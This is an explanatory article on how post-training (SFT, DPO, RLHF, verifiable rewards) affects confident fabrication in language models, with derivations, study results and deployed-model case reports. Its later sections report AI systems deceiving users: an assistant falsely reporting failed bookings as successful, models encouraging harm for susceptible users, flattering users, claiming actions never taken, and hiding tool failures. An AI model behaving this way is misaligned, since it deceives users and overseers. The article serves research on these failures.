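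Each stage made the model more confident on questions it was less likely to get right. The share of errors rose faster among the net additions to confident answers than among all confident answers. SFT increased the share of confident answers by 7.64 percentage points, of which errors made up 0.88 points, or 12%. Errors made up 17% of the net increase for DPO and 24% for RLVR.

These numbers do not show that the model became wrong more often, since a false answer whose probability rose from 0.6 to 0.97 during training was a hallucination both before and after. The rise matters most for software that flags low-probability answers for review, because it would no longer flag this one. The threshold is also less strict than it sounds, because three tokens at 0.95 each give the whole answer a probability of only 0.86. Even a well-calibrated model would therefore be wrong on some of these answers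 more than one time in twenty.

Repeated sampling, a common way to catch guesses, fails on many of the same errors. A model that is guessing should give different answers on different tries. But when Huang and colleagues resampled the confident errors of an instruction-tuned Mistral model ten times, with some randomness, about 68% of the answers were the same. Disagreement among samples separated right from wrong answers fairly well in the base models, with a score of 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but the score was 0.51 in the tuned models.

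Answer length complicates the comparison in a second family, built on Mistral 7B. The base model made 186 confident errors, its SFT version 13, and its DPO version, Zephyr, 655. The drop after SFT reflects a change in answer format, not greater caution. The model had started to answer in full sentences, whose ordinary words ("the", "is") have many alternatives and lower the average probability. At a lower threshold of 0.80, the SFT version made slightly more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341. The Tülu series is the better comparison because its answers stayed at about three tokens throughout.

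### How far to trust the counts

Huang and colleagues also compared five base models with their finished instruction-tuned versions and reported 10 to 35 times as many confident errors in the tuned versions. These multiples are uncertain because the paper's main and appendix tables are inconsistent. For the Llama 3.1 base model, on what should be the same questions, the paper reports 63 confident errors in the stage-by-stage comparison, 38 in the main table and 23 in the breakdown by dataset. For Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model, the increase is 35-fold in one table and 10-fold in another.

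The main table shows tuning lowering Mistral 7B's accuracy from 52.3% to 41.6%, but the breakdown by dataset implies a rise from about 36% to 48%. The extra errors would need quite different explanations depending on whether accuracy fell or rose. The Tülu counts do match their percentages, and finished models make more confident errors than their base models in every version of the figures. Two annotators also reviewed 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 493 as real falsehoods, which supports the labels.

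The prompt's format also complicates the comparison, because chat models are trained on questions wrapped in markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Huang and colleagues gave tuned models questions without these markers to see how much of the effect lay in the models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

| Model | Base | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, bare question | Share of the rise that remains |
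|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

The paper's counts of confident errors cast doubt on its conclusion that the weights account for most of the overconfidence. When a bare question replaces the chat format, about half of the rise in these errors remains for Mistral only, and most of it disappears for Llama. The bare question is also an imperfect control, since the base models saw two worked examples as well. Still, users meet the models in the chat format, and tuning taught the models to respond to it in this way. The table is mainly a reason not to treat a base-to-chat comparison as a measure of changed knowledge or of raters' influence.

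### Why DPO keeps widening the gap

Huang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why preference training would inflate confidence. DPO works on a pair of answers, the preferred $y_w$ and the rejected $y_l$. Let $\Delta$ be how much training has raised the first relative to the second:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}$$

With β as the inverse of the penalty coefficient, as before, DPO minimises

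$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\beta}\right), \qquad \frac{dL}{d\Delta} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The derivative is negative for every finite $\Delta$, so widening the gap always lowers the loss a little further. With a β of 10, the push is 0.05 at the start and 0.00067 once $\Delta$ has reached 50. That is about 75 times weaker, but it never reaches zero.

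If two answers in a pair name different invented towns, a rater may pick the first. The model has no record of the scientist, so it starts with low probabilities for both towns. DPO cannot supply the missing fact, but it can keep making the chosen town more probable relative to the other for as long as training lasts. Huang and colleagues argue that the model does this by stretching the scores in its final layers, which turns a diffuse guess into a near-certain one. Measurements on Mistral are consistent with this, as the top token's lead over the runner-up stays near zero through most of the network and grows in roughly the last 15% of the layers.

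The argument needs each pair to have a single verdict. If many raters judge the same pair and a fraction $p$ choose the first answer, the average loss is lowest where

$$\frac{\Delta}{\beta} = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is finite unless everyone agrees. For the birthplace pair that raters split 63.5% to 36.5%, the gap stops at 0.55, the reward gap calculated earlier. Real datasets usually have one verdict per pair, so nothing in the data records the disagreement, and the loss treats a near coin toss as a certainty.

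The derivation also has no term for truth, so it applies equally when the preferred answer is correct. This fits the simultaneous rise in correct confident answers. If raters preferred "I don't know", the same effect would make the model more certain to abstain. Because the formula describes only DPO, it cannot explain the increases after SFT and RLVR, which have different objectives. A broader cause, such as training that rewards a single answer over a spread of possibilities, may contribute to the increases after all three.

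### A ceiling on the gap

Their remedy puts a limit on the quantity inside the loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\min\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\beta},\; C\right)\right), \qquad C = 3.8\, e^{-H/\ln |V|}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the starting model's predictions for the prompt, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Once $\Delta/\beta$ passes the ceiling $C$, the loss stops changing and the pair no longer affects training. For a model with no uncertainty, the ceiling is 3.8, which corresponds to a 97.8% preference for the chosen answer. Uncertainty lowers it only modestly, to 3.0, or 95%, for the Tülu SFT model's average entropy of 2.8 and Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

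Huang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B for ten passes over a set of preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, with and without the ceiling. AI judges, not people, had labelled the pairs.

| Passes | Confident errors, ordinary DPO | Accuracy | Confident errors, with ceiling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 47.6% | 1,591 | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 46.8% | 1,612 | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 43.8% | 1,559 | 47.6% |
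| 10 | 2,137 | 42.9% | 1,480 | 47.6% |

After eight passes through the training data, the ceiling prevents 850 confident errors, 35% of the total, and the model keeps the accuracy that ordinary DPO loses. After one pass, the ceiling prevents only 39. The set had just 3,000 pairs, and training on it for ten passes was a deliberate stress test, so the large benefit applies to training that repeats the same few comparisons many times.

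The ceiling mostly stops confident errors from increasing further. The paper reports 1,615 for the starting checkpoint and 1,480 for the best result. Elsewhere it gives 1,630 for the instruction-tuned model with no extra DPO, which is the figure shown here after one pass. The effect varies by model. On a Llama 3.1 SFT model, ordinary DPO raised confident errors from 102 to 132, while the bounded version reduced them to 94. On Qwen3-8B, the gap never grew out of control and the ceiling made no real difference. The method does not check whether the preferred answer is true, so a model trained with a perfectly bounded gap could still name a town every time, only with somewhat less certainty.

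The information a model needs to hallucinate less may survive preference training. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a late layer's activations to tell confident right answers from confident wrong ones. The classifiers scored 0.809 for the Mistral base model and 0.804 after ten passes of ordinary DPO, where 0.5 is chance. Preference training seems to have changed how the model expresses its guesses more than it changed the information in its activations about whether those guesses are right.

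### InstructGPT's improvement and its baseline

The best-known counterevidence comes from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that it hallucinated about half as often as GPT-3 (21% versus 41%) on closed-domain tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the text the user supplied. All but the smallest version of InstructGPT also gave more truthful and informative answers than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

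GPT-3 is a base model, so InstructGPT differs from it by both SFT and RLHF. The charts in OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), also include the SFT version.

| Measure | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-domain hallucination (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

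According to these OpenAI figures, training on written examples reduced closed-domain hallucination, and RLHF then reversed part of that improvement. The hallucination rate more than doubled, from 7.8% for the SFT model to 17.2% for InstructGPT. The paper gives 21% instead of 17.2%, which is also well above 7.8%. Someone who compared InstructGPT only with GPT-3 would credit preference training with an improvement that came before it.

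The pattern is reversed on TruthfulQA, where SFT did not improve the score and RLHF doubled it. The doubling probably overstates the improvement, since Ouyang and colleagues describe the gains in human evaluations as small but significant and credit two of the test's creators with pointing out that automatic scoring had exaggerated them. An improvement is still what the checking example would predict for popular myths, which raters can often recognise unaided.

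It is less clear why raters would accept more additions in closed-domain tasks, because they had the source text. Like Wen's raters, they may not have had the patience to check everything. Preference training can also lengthen answers, which leaves more room for unsupported claims. In the Mistral family that Huang and colleagues tested, wrong answers grew from about 12 tokens after SFT to about 41 after DPO. OpenAI did not separate these possibilities, and its hallucination rates come from labelers who could also have missed some additions.

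InstructGPT also shows that preference training can push models towards caution. OpenAI's researchers told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. The resulting model sometimes hedged too much, offering several possible answers to a simple question even when the context made the answer clear. The researchers suspected that labelers had rewarded hedging and that the reward model had learned this preference. This is the opposite of the usual complaint, and it suggests that a developer's instructions to labelers can change whether training rewards caution or confidence.

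The repaired reading experiment is a more recent case in which preference training helped. The reward model was trained on ordinary Chatbot Arena votes, with no special instruction about honesty, yet accuracy rose by 23 points once the reward model's input included the story. The experiment tested a choice between two options, which is easier than deciding whether to abstain, and it did not count invented quotations. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that ordinary preferences always favour invention.

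### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

A rival explanation is that the model may learn to hallucinate during SFT, before raters compare any answers. In SFT, a model learns to imitate answers written by people who knew the facts or had looked them up. If an example gives the birthplace of a chemist about whom the model has no record, the model can't work out the town, but it can learn to answer questions about unfamiliar chemists by naming one. It then names towns for other unfamiliar people too. In their review of earlier work, Hu and colleagues list the difficulty of acquiring new facts during fine-tuning among the sources of hallucination.

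This explanation predicts that confident errors start to increase at SFT, and in the Tülu series they do. They rose 4.1-fold at SFT, compared with 2.4-fold at DPO and 1.4-fold at RLVR. But SFT also doubled the share of answers that were confident and right. Any training on single written answers teaches a model to concentrate its probability, whether or not it knows the fact, so the rise at SFT doesn't prove that unknown facts caused it. To separate the two possible causes, researchers would have to sort the training examples by whether the base model already knew the answer, then train on each group separately.

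Confident errors in the finished models often involve missing knowledge. Huang and colleagues found that when Mistral made confident errors on the more obscure questions, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 42nd among the model's candidate tokens, compared with 6th on the trivia questions. The trivia errors look more like cases where the model had some memory of the right answer but overrode it, while on the obscure questions it often had little memory of the answer.

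The reading experiment may contain an accidental example of the same habit. Its SFT stage used 531 human answers and arguments about stories averaging 5,000 tokens, but Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096, so it could not have read all of a typical story. Imitating the human examples would then teach it to cite evidence it had not seen. Wen and colleagues did not test this explanation, and other causes are possible. But the SFT model was already inventing evidence before any reward was involved, so RLHF refined the fabrication in their experiment rather than introducing it.

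In InstructGPT's closed-domain results, by contrast, SFT sharply lowered hallucination. This is what one would expect if the problem is facts the model doesn't know. Everything needed for a summary is in the supplied text, so the written examples train the model to use that text without requiring facts from outside it.

The two explanations can also work together. Preference pairs often contain answers written by another model that include facts the trained model doesn't know. When DPO raises the probability of such an answer, it may teach the model to fabricate, as SFT does. A rater who chose the answer for its clear structure would then have encouraged fabrication without preferring it.

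### Rewards from an answer key

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) provides a second way to test the raters' role, because a program gives the reward. In the Tülu series, RLVR raised the number of confident errors from 621 to 852, or 37%. Raters' preference for confident prose cannot be the direct cause of this increase, but it may have had an indirect effect because the model had already been through DPO.

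Kalai and colleagues' argument about benchmarks may apply here. A reward that treats a wrong answer no worse than an abstention would train the model out of abstaining. The Tülu results are compatible with this but do not test it, since the models were told to give only a name and never had the option to abstain. The extra confidence could equally arise because this kind of training favours whichever answer has succeeded before.

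Wen and colleagues repeated their training but rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right option and the programming model only for passing every test. People then judged answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness went up this time. Approval rose slightly or fell, and approval of wrong answers grew far less than it had under the rater-like rewards.

On the reading questions, the model's explanations became unconvincing because the reward depended on the chosen letter, not the argument. Raters often answered that they were unsure. The verified reward removed the incentive to persuade but still encouraged guessing, since a model choosing between two options is right half the time even if it has read nothing, and it had no option to answer "I can't tell".

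The contrast is clearer in the programming task, where a program supplied the reward in both conditions. Rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests led to wrong code that fooled people, while rewarding it for passing all the tests mostly did not. The difference came from how much the reward checked. A weak automatic test can miss the same errors as a hurried human rater, so a "verifiable" reward is not necessarily a good one.

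However, reinforcement learning on hard problems does not necessarily make a model guess. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini are both reasoning models, but GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the SimpleQA questions, while o4-mini guessed at nearly all of them. Their scores do not show which part of training caused the difference.

### How much comes from raters' preferences

In the Tülu counts, confident errors increased by 789 from the base model to the finished one. As a rough division, SFT accounts for 195 of them (25%), DPO for 363 (46%) and RLVR for 231 (29%). DPO, the preference training stage, contributed the most, but more than half of the increase came during SFT and RLVR, which don't train on preferences between answers.

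Even the 46% probably overstates the effect of the preferences themselves. DPO widens the gap between two answers whatever the reason for the choice, even if the labels are random. A fair test would train three copies of one SFT model on the same pairs, using the raters' choices for the first, choices from an answer key for the second, and coin tosses for the third. Only the difference between the first copy and the others would reflect what raters like. The order of the training stages also matters, because each stage starts from a model that the previous one has already made more certain.

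Wen's experiments come closest to that test. They compared rewards modelled on people's judgments with rewards based on the answer key, keeping everything else the same, and the choice of reward clearly mattered. The former produced wrong answers that hurried people accepted. On the reading task, the model could seldom have found the right answer, so the size of the effect there is weak evidence about questions that a model can answer. It is more relevant to questions about obscure birthplaces, but the model in that experiment was not free to abstain. None of these comparisons measured how often a model says "I don't know" to such questions before and after preference training, though the incentive should change that rate first.

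## Experiments that repeat the training loop

To test whether fabrication keeps growing over repeated preference training, researchers need to run several rounds with new judgments in each, rather than compare a model before and after one round. Most researchers who have run several rounds measured something other than truthfulness, such as a simulated judge's score, raters' preference for the newer model, or a trait like optimism.

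### Early rounds at Anthropic and Meta

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models from Anthropic's weekly rounds of 2022 to ones trained without the new comparisons. But the new models had about 20% more data, so *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also reports a control experiment with two policies, each trained on about 44,000 comparisons. The first policy's comparisons contained only answers from the earliest model, while the second's were an equal mix of those, best-of-N answers and answers from the weekly RLHF models. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mix.

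That control measured only preference. In the paper, RLHF did improve large models' TruthfulQA scores, but those models were trained without the weekly data, so the scores can't show a trend over rounds. TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, was the only standard language benchmark on which the larger RLHF models did not beat their base models.

Judging answers also seems to have become harder as the models improved. The final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time for answers from the earliest model, 70% for best-of-N answers and 67% for answers from the weekly models. Either the reward model or the crowdworkers may have struggled to tell which of two good answers was better.

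Meta's five versions of *Llama 2* show how a model can lose a skill between rounds. Up to the third version, each one learned only from its predecessor's best-scoring answers. The third was worse at writing rhymes, which the developers noticed by reading its poems. They then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data and report that this solved the problem. A model could stop saying "I don't know" in the same way if such answers seldom score highest. The developers tracked the versions with reward scores and win rates, which don't distinguish true answers from convincing ones.

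### Four rounds with a simulated judge

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, is the most systematic study of repeated rounds of preference training. In each of four rounds, the latest policy, a 410-million-parameter model, wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which stood in for human raters, picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on these choices, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly every set-up with eight random seeds.

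In the first round the gold score rose and then collapsed, falling below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model passed about 200. In later rounds, when the researchers pooled all the comparisons and restarted the policy from the SFT model each time, the small reward model's scores came closer to the gold scores, and the policy could move much further from the SFT model before the gold score collapsed. The gains levelled off after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

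Pooling the comparisons worked best. By the last round it gave the reward model four times as much data, which explains part of its advantage. But reward models trained on only the newest 1,000 instructions, or on a sample of the same size from all rounds, also did better than the first-round model. Fresh answers therefore helped even with the same amount of data. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did no better than using the latest one, although some ways of combining larger reward models came close to pooling.

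The policy's starting point also affected the results. Restarting each round from the SFT model was the most reliable choice, and continuing from the previous round's policy was the worst. The carried-over policies overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth, even though the gold model was still labelling their answers. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's answers had become too alike for training to find better ones. Starting each round from a blend of the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement, but the worst runs did not recover.

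The same loss of variety could make fabrication hard to undo. Suppose a policy is asked where obscure scientists were born, and it invents a town 99% of the time and abstains 1% of the time. If it writes two answers to each of 1,000 such questions, only about 20 pairs will contain one invented town and one abstention, compared with about 320 if it invented a town 20% of the time. Even raters who looked up every birthplace would have few chances to choose an abstention over an invented town.

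The experiment did not measure factual error. If the gold model preferred invented towns to "I don't know", a narrowing gap would mean that the small reward model had learned this preference more accurately.

Wolf and colleagues also consider whether such a loop must converge. They call a reward model *performatively stable* if training a policy against it and then refitting it to that policy's answers gives the same reward model back. The usual proof that repeated retraining reaches such a point requires small changes in the reward to cause only small changes in the policy, and RLHF does not guarantee that. Even a stable reward model could favour false answers, such as invented towns, if raters never check them.

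### Carrying the weights forward

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran repeated DPO without a judge to pick the preferred answers. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They first trained small models to show a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone. In each later round, the latest model's answer counted as preferred and the original model's as rejected. GPT-4o-mini then scored how strongly the answers showed the trait.

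Optimism and mysticism usually kept growing, in some runs to an extreme, when each round continued from the previous round's weights. When each round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stayed level or faded. They grew in only one restarted configuration, and stopped growing after the second round. This matches the birthplace example, where the fabrication rate kept climbing with a moving anchor but not with a fixed one. As in that example, the continued runs also accumulate more optimisation, which could cause the rise without any feedback.

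Roe and colleagues also ran 270 trials of plain imitation, in which each model learned from documents that the previous model had written. A trait grew in only 12 of these trials. Unlike Meta's method, the trials did not involve selecting the answers with the highest scores.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that an existing bias kept growing in early rounds of RLHF and was largely suppressed by the fifth, but answer quality fell. More and more of the new comparisons were between two biased answers, which diluted the preference for the bias in the pooled data. Such dilution would help with invented birthplaces only if the policy restarted from a model that still sometimes abstained.

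### Users who cannot see the error

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. It used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which, like DPO, has no reward model to retrain, but which learns from ratings of single answers. Each round used conversations with the latest version of the model, and the rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising.

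In one task, a user asks the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to rate the assistant poorly when it mentioned the error. Over rounds of training, the assistant stopped mentioning it and began reporting that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead discouraged the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York, or kept asking for details as if there had been no error. GPT-4o-mini counted these behaviours as training progressed, so this is one of the few experiments that track a false statement over rounds.

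Unlike a chatbot that invents a birthplace, this assistant had the true information, as did the one that hides a failed installation in Lang and colleagues' model. In the booking task, every simulated user had the same blind spot and never discovered the lie, but a real customer would find out at the airport. The result shows that false statements can spread quickly when every round of ratings rewards them, but not how often real ratings reward them.

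Williams and colleagues also varied the share of users who rewarded bad behaviour, in a task where people described problems such as drug use to a chatbot therapist. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving the others sensible advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. An increase in fabrication that affected only obscure questions could be just as hard to see in an average score.

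### Hallucination measured over rounds

*CAFE* (2026) trained search agents, which can look things up before they answer, in five cycles of reinforcement learning followed by a preference-based update. The average hallucination rate across seven question-answering datasets fell from 29.88% to 12.60%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with rewards for the final answer lowered the rate to 17.63%, about 70% of the full decrease, so most of the improvement did not depend on the more elaborate feedback. The paper does not report rates for the cycles between the start and end of training.

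*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) gives an example of one false claim over three rounds of preference training. Asked about gremolata, an Italian condiment, the starting model wrongly said it came from the Veneto region. After the first round, the model repeated the mistake and added the city of Padua. After the second, it gave no origin, and after the third, it gave the accepted one, Lombardy and Milan. The researchers chose this example to illustrate improvement, so it doesn't show what typically happens, but a test after the first round alone would have shown the fabrication becoming more detailed.

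*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used repeated DPO to train models to put another model's activations into words. The overall score rose steadily across rounds, but accuracy on exact names and numbers gradually fell for a model built on Qwen3-4B and stayed fairly stable for one built on Llama-3.1-8B. The outputs also grew longer and more repetitive. The accuracy measure counts both wrong and missing details, so its decline does not prove that the Qwen model invented more. It does show that a rising overall score can hide a loss of accuracy on the kind of detail that fabrication involves.

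Another approach produces the labels without a judge. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025), the latest version of the model describes an image and then adds errors to its own description. DPO trains the model to prefer the original to the altered version, and the process repeats. The altered version should be worse, but the original may already contain a mistake, and the comparison doesn't penalise a mistake that appears in both.

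Training with a correct answer key can still strengthen false claims if the key covers only part of what the model writes. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tracked individual false claims during reinforcement learning, in which a model constantly trains on its own new answers. The reward depended only on the final answer. The researchers looked for cases where the model reached the right answer but made a false claim in its reasoning, then tested at eight checkpoints whether it would pick that claim in a multiple-choice question.

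Across six models and two datasets, models picked their own rewarded false claims 4.83 percentage points more often after the reward. For false claims from questions outside the training set, the increase was 0.17 points. When "None of the above" was an option, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after the reward. They retained claims they had withdrawn during their reasoning about as well as claims they had let stand. The effect also lasted through a second pass over the data.

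The effect was strongest on hard questions, probably because of how the training algorithm, GRPO, scales rewards. It samples several answers to a question, subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, each correct one receives

$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

With one correct answer in eight, this is about 2.6, and with seven in eight it is about 0.38. A false claim that happens to accompany a rare correct answer is therefore reinforced about seven times as strongly as one that accompanies a common correct answer. Picking a claim from a list differs from volunteering it, so these figures do not translate directly into a hallucination rate. However, Atmakuru and Goyal also found that the models became more likely to generate the rewarded claims.

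### Label quality and its limits

Whether hallucination rises or falls seems to depend on what the new labels reward. False booking reports multiplied because the users who supplied the ratings could not see the error, while hallucination fell in search agents trained largely on whether their answers were correct. But these experiments differ in nearly everything else, including the model, the task and the training method, so label quality is a plausible but not established explanation.

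Good labels are not always enough to discourage fabrication. Labels from the gold model could not correct policies whose outputs had become too uniform, and checking answers against a key did not expose false claims in the reasoning. The labels have to cover the specific false claim, and the policy still has to produce an alternative, such as an abstention, that raters can choose.

Simulated judges, such as the gold model or the frozen model in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, also cannot start checking more often when made-up claims become common, as human raters might. Anthropic and Meta used human raters, but their reports do not show how fabrication changed from round to round.

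### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to track fabrication over rounds of training with human raters who cannot check the answers, or with models that judge their own answers. Such a measurement could still be in the appendix of a paper on another topic.

A suitable experiment would begin with one SFT model and a set of obscure questions that the model cannot answer but whose answers can be found in archives. It would also include some questions the model can answer, to test whether the model learns to abstain too often. One group of raters could not look anything up, a second could search freely while the software recorded each search, and a third would have the answers. For each group, one policy would restart from the SFT model every round and another would continue from the last round. A further policy would train once, on the first round's comparisons, with as much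 optimisation as the continued policy receives across all its rounds.

After every round, the researchers would measure fabrication, abstention and accuracy on separate test questions. With 1,000 obscure questions, a fabrication rate near 20% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a rise to 25% would stand out from sampling noise. They would also score a fixed set of invented answers and abstentions with each new reward model to detect reward drift even if the policy's answers had changed.

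| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fabrication rises every round and ends well above the level after the single long run | Fresh comparisons amplify it |
| Fabrication rises every round but ends at the same level as after the long run | More optimisation is enough to explain the rise |
| Fabrication rises in the first round and then stays level | The incentive exists but does not compound |
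| Fabrication rises without lookup and falls when raters have the answers | Rater error drives the rise |

Four rounds with 1,000 comparisons per round for each policy would take 21,000 comparisons, because the restarted and continued policies can share the first round. Anthropic collected 22,000 in about five weeks. But training runs vary, so the experiment needs repeating, and each repeat produces different answers that need new ratings from the second round on. Eight repeats, the number Wolf and colleagues used, would take 147,000 comparisons, which helps explain why researchers usually simulate the judge.

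## What can be seen in deployed systems

Experiments with simulated judges cannot show what happened to the chatbots people use. Evidence about those chatbots comes from companies' accounts of their own mistakes, outside tests, and *system cards*, the documents in which companies publish safety tests of a new model. Almost none of this evidence includes the ratings used to train the models.

"Fabrication persists after release" can mean three things. The simplest is that a released model keeps fabricating answers because its weights no longer change. A tester could show this by asking the model questions it cannot answer, with and without the product's search tool.

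Later versions might also inherit the habit, for example if the company reuses comparisons or trains on example answers written by an older model. To find evidence of this, researchers would need to run the same test on successive versions with the same tools, and know something about what training data the versions share.

Everyday use might also amplify hallucinations. If users reward confident fabrications, and the company trains the next version on their reactions or on the old model's answers, the next version might fabricate more. To establish this feedback loop, researchers would have to show that users' ratings favour fabrications, that the company trained on those ratings, and that the resulting version fabricates more than one trained without them. A rising hallucination rate is not enough evidence, because companies change many other things between versions.

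### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest public case of user feedback shifting a model's reward is an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model had become too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. That night they changed the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

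OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. After supervised fine-tuning, the company runs reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations.

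Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison with the same update without the thumbs data, so how much that data contributed is unknown.

The birthplace example shows how mixing a good reward signal with a worse one could affect fabrication. Suppose the primary reward comes from raters who check half of their comparisons, which gives an invented town a reward gap of −0.51. A second reward comes from users who never check, which gives it a gap of 0.85. If the company takes a weighted average of the two, the fabrication rate after training (starting from 20%, with β = 4) depends on the weight given to users' ratings.

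| Weight on users' ratings (assumed numbers) | Combined reward gap | Fabrication rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.51 | 3% |
| 20% | −0.24 | 9% |
| 37.5% | 0 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.17 | 33% |

At a weight of 20%, the combined reward still favours "I don't know", but the model fabricates three times as often as it would without the users' ratings. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

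The company's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of its pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. In *A/B tests*, which give a small share of users the new model and compare their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company relied on the evaluations and A/B tests and launched the model.

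The A/B test gave users' approval a second way to influence the product. Even if no thumbs-up had been used in the reward, the company would still have consulted users' ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns when deciding which model to release. This resembles best-of-N selection, but among whole models instead of single answers. If users cannot tell an invented birthplace from a real one, a candidate model that invents more facts could do well in such a test.

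The episode confirms that a major company trained a model on ratings from live users, which earlier experiments had only simulated, and that its tests didn't catch the resulting flattery and agreement. But the episode didn't concern invented facts, and it doesn't show an error growing from one version to the next, because it involved a single update that the company withdrew within days.

A comparable shift towards fabrication might have lasted longer, because an invented birthplace looks the same as a real one, while anyone can see that a chatbot is gushing over a bad idea. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination at the time, but mostly used them to track progress rather than to block launches. It has since promised to treat hallucination and deception as possible reasons to hold a model back.

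### What the system cards report

Companies keep changing the tests in their system cards, so hallucination rates can rise or fall from one card to the next without any change in the models. Comparisons between model versions on the same test are more useful for finding a trend, and OpenAI has published the most of these.

OpenAI's 2025 system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini reported that they hallucinated more than earlier models, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more*. The same article cites a finding by the research lab Transluce that o3 often described actions it had not taken, such as running Python code. OpenAI trained both models heavily with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked, so raters' preferences are only one possible cause.

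Hallucination rates rose in some later versions and fell in others. Aigazine's summary of the GPT-5.2 system card gives rates for three versions on prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, with answers graded by a model with web access. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.5 Instant. The main documents for the most recent models are OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the GPT-6.2 card from November 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 reports the GPT-6.2 card's figures in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026).

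| Versions compared | What the test counts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.1 Thinking | Responses with at least one major error | 7.3% to 8.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking | Responses with at least one major error | 8.8% to 5.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant | Inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged | 37.3% fewer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Factual errors in conversations that users had flagged | "Substantially fewer" |
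| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | Concealing an obstacle, such as a missing file | 11.09% to 22.28% |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | Inventing an answer when the search tool fails | 7.58% to 23.00% |

Figures are comparable only within a row. The last two rows are the closest to the birthplace example, since the model lacks information and can either admit this or cover it up. They also follow a large improvement on what seems to be a similar test. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to mention a broken search tool ten times as often as Astra. A behavior that fell so sharply in one release and then tripled in the next does not look like slow accumulation.

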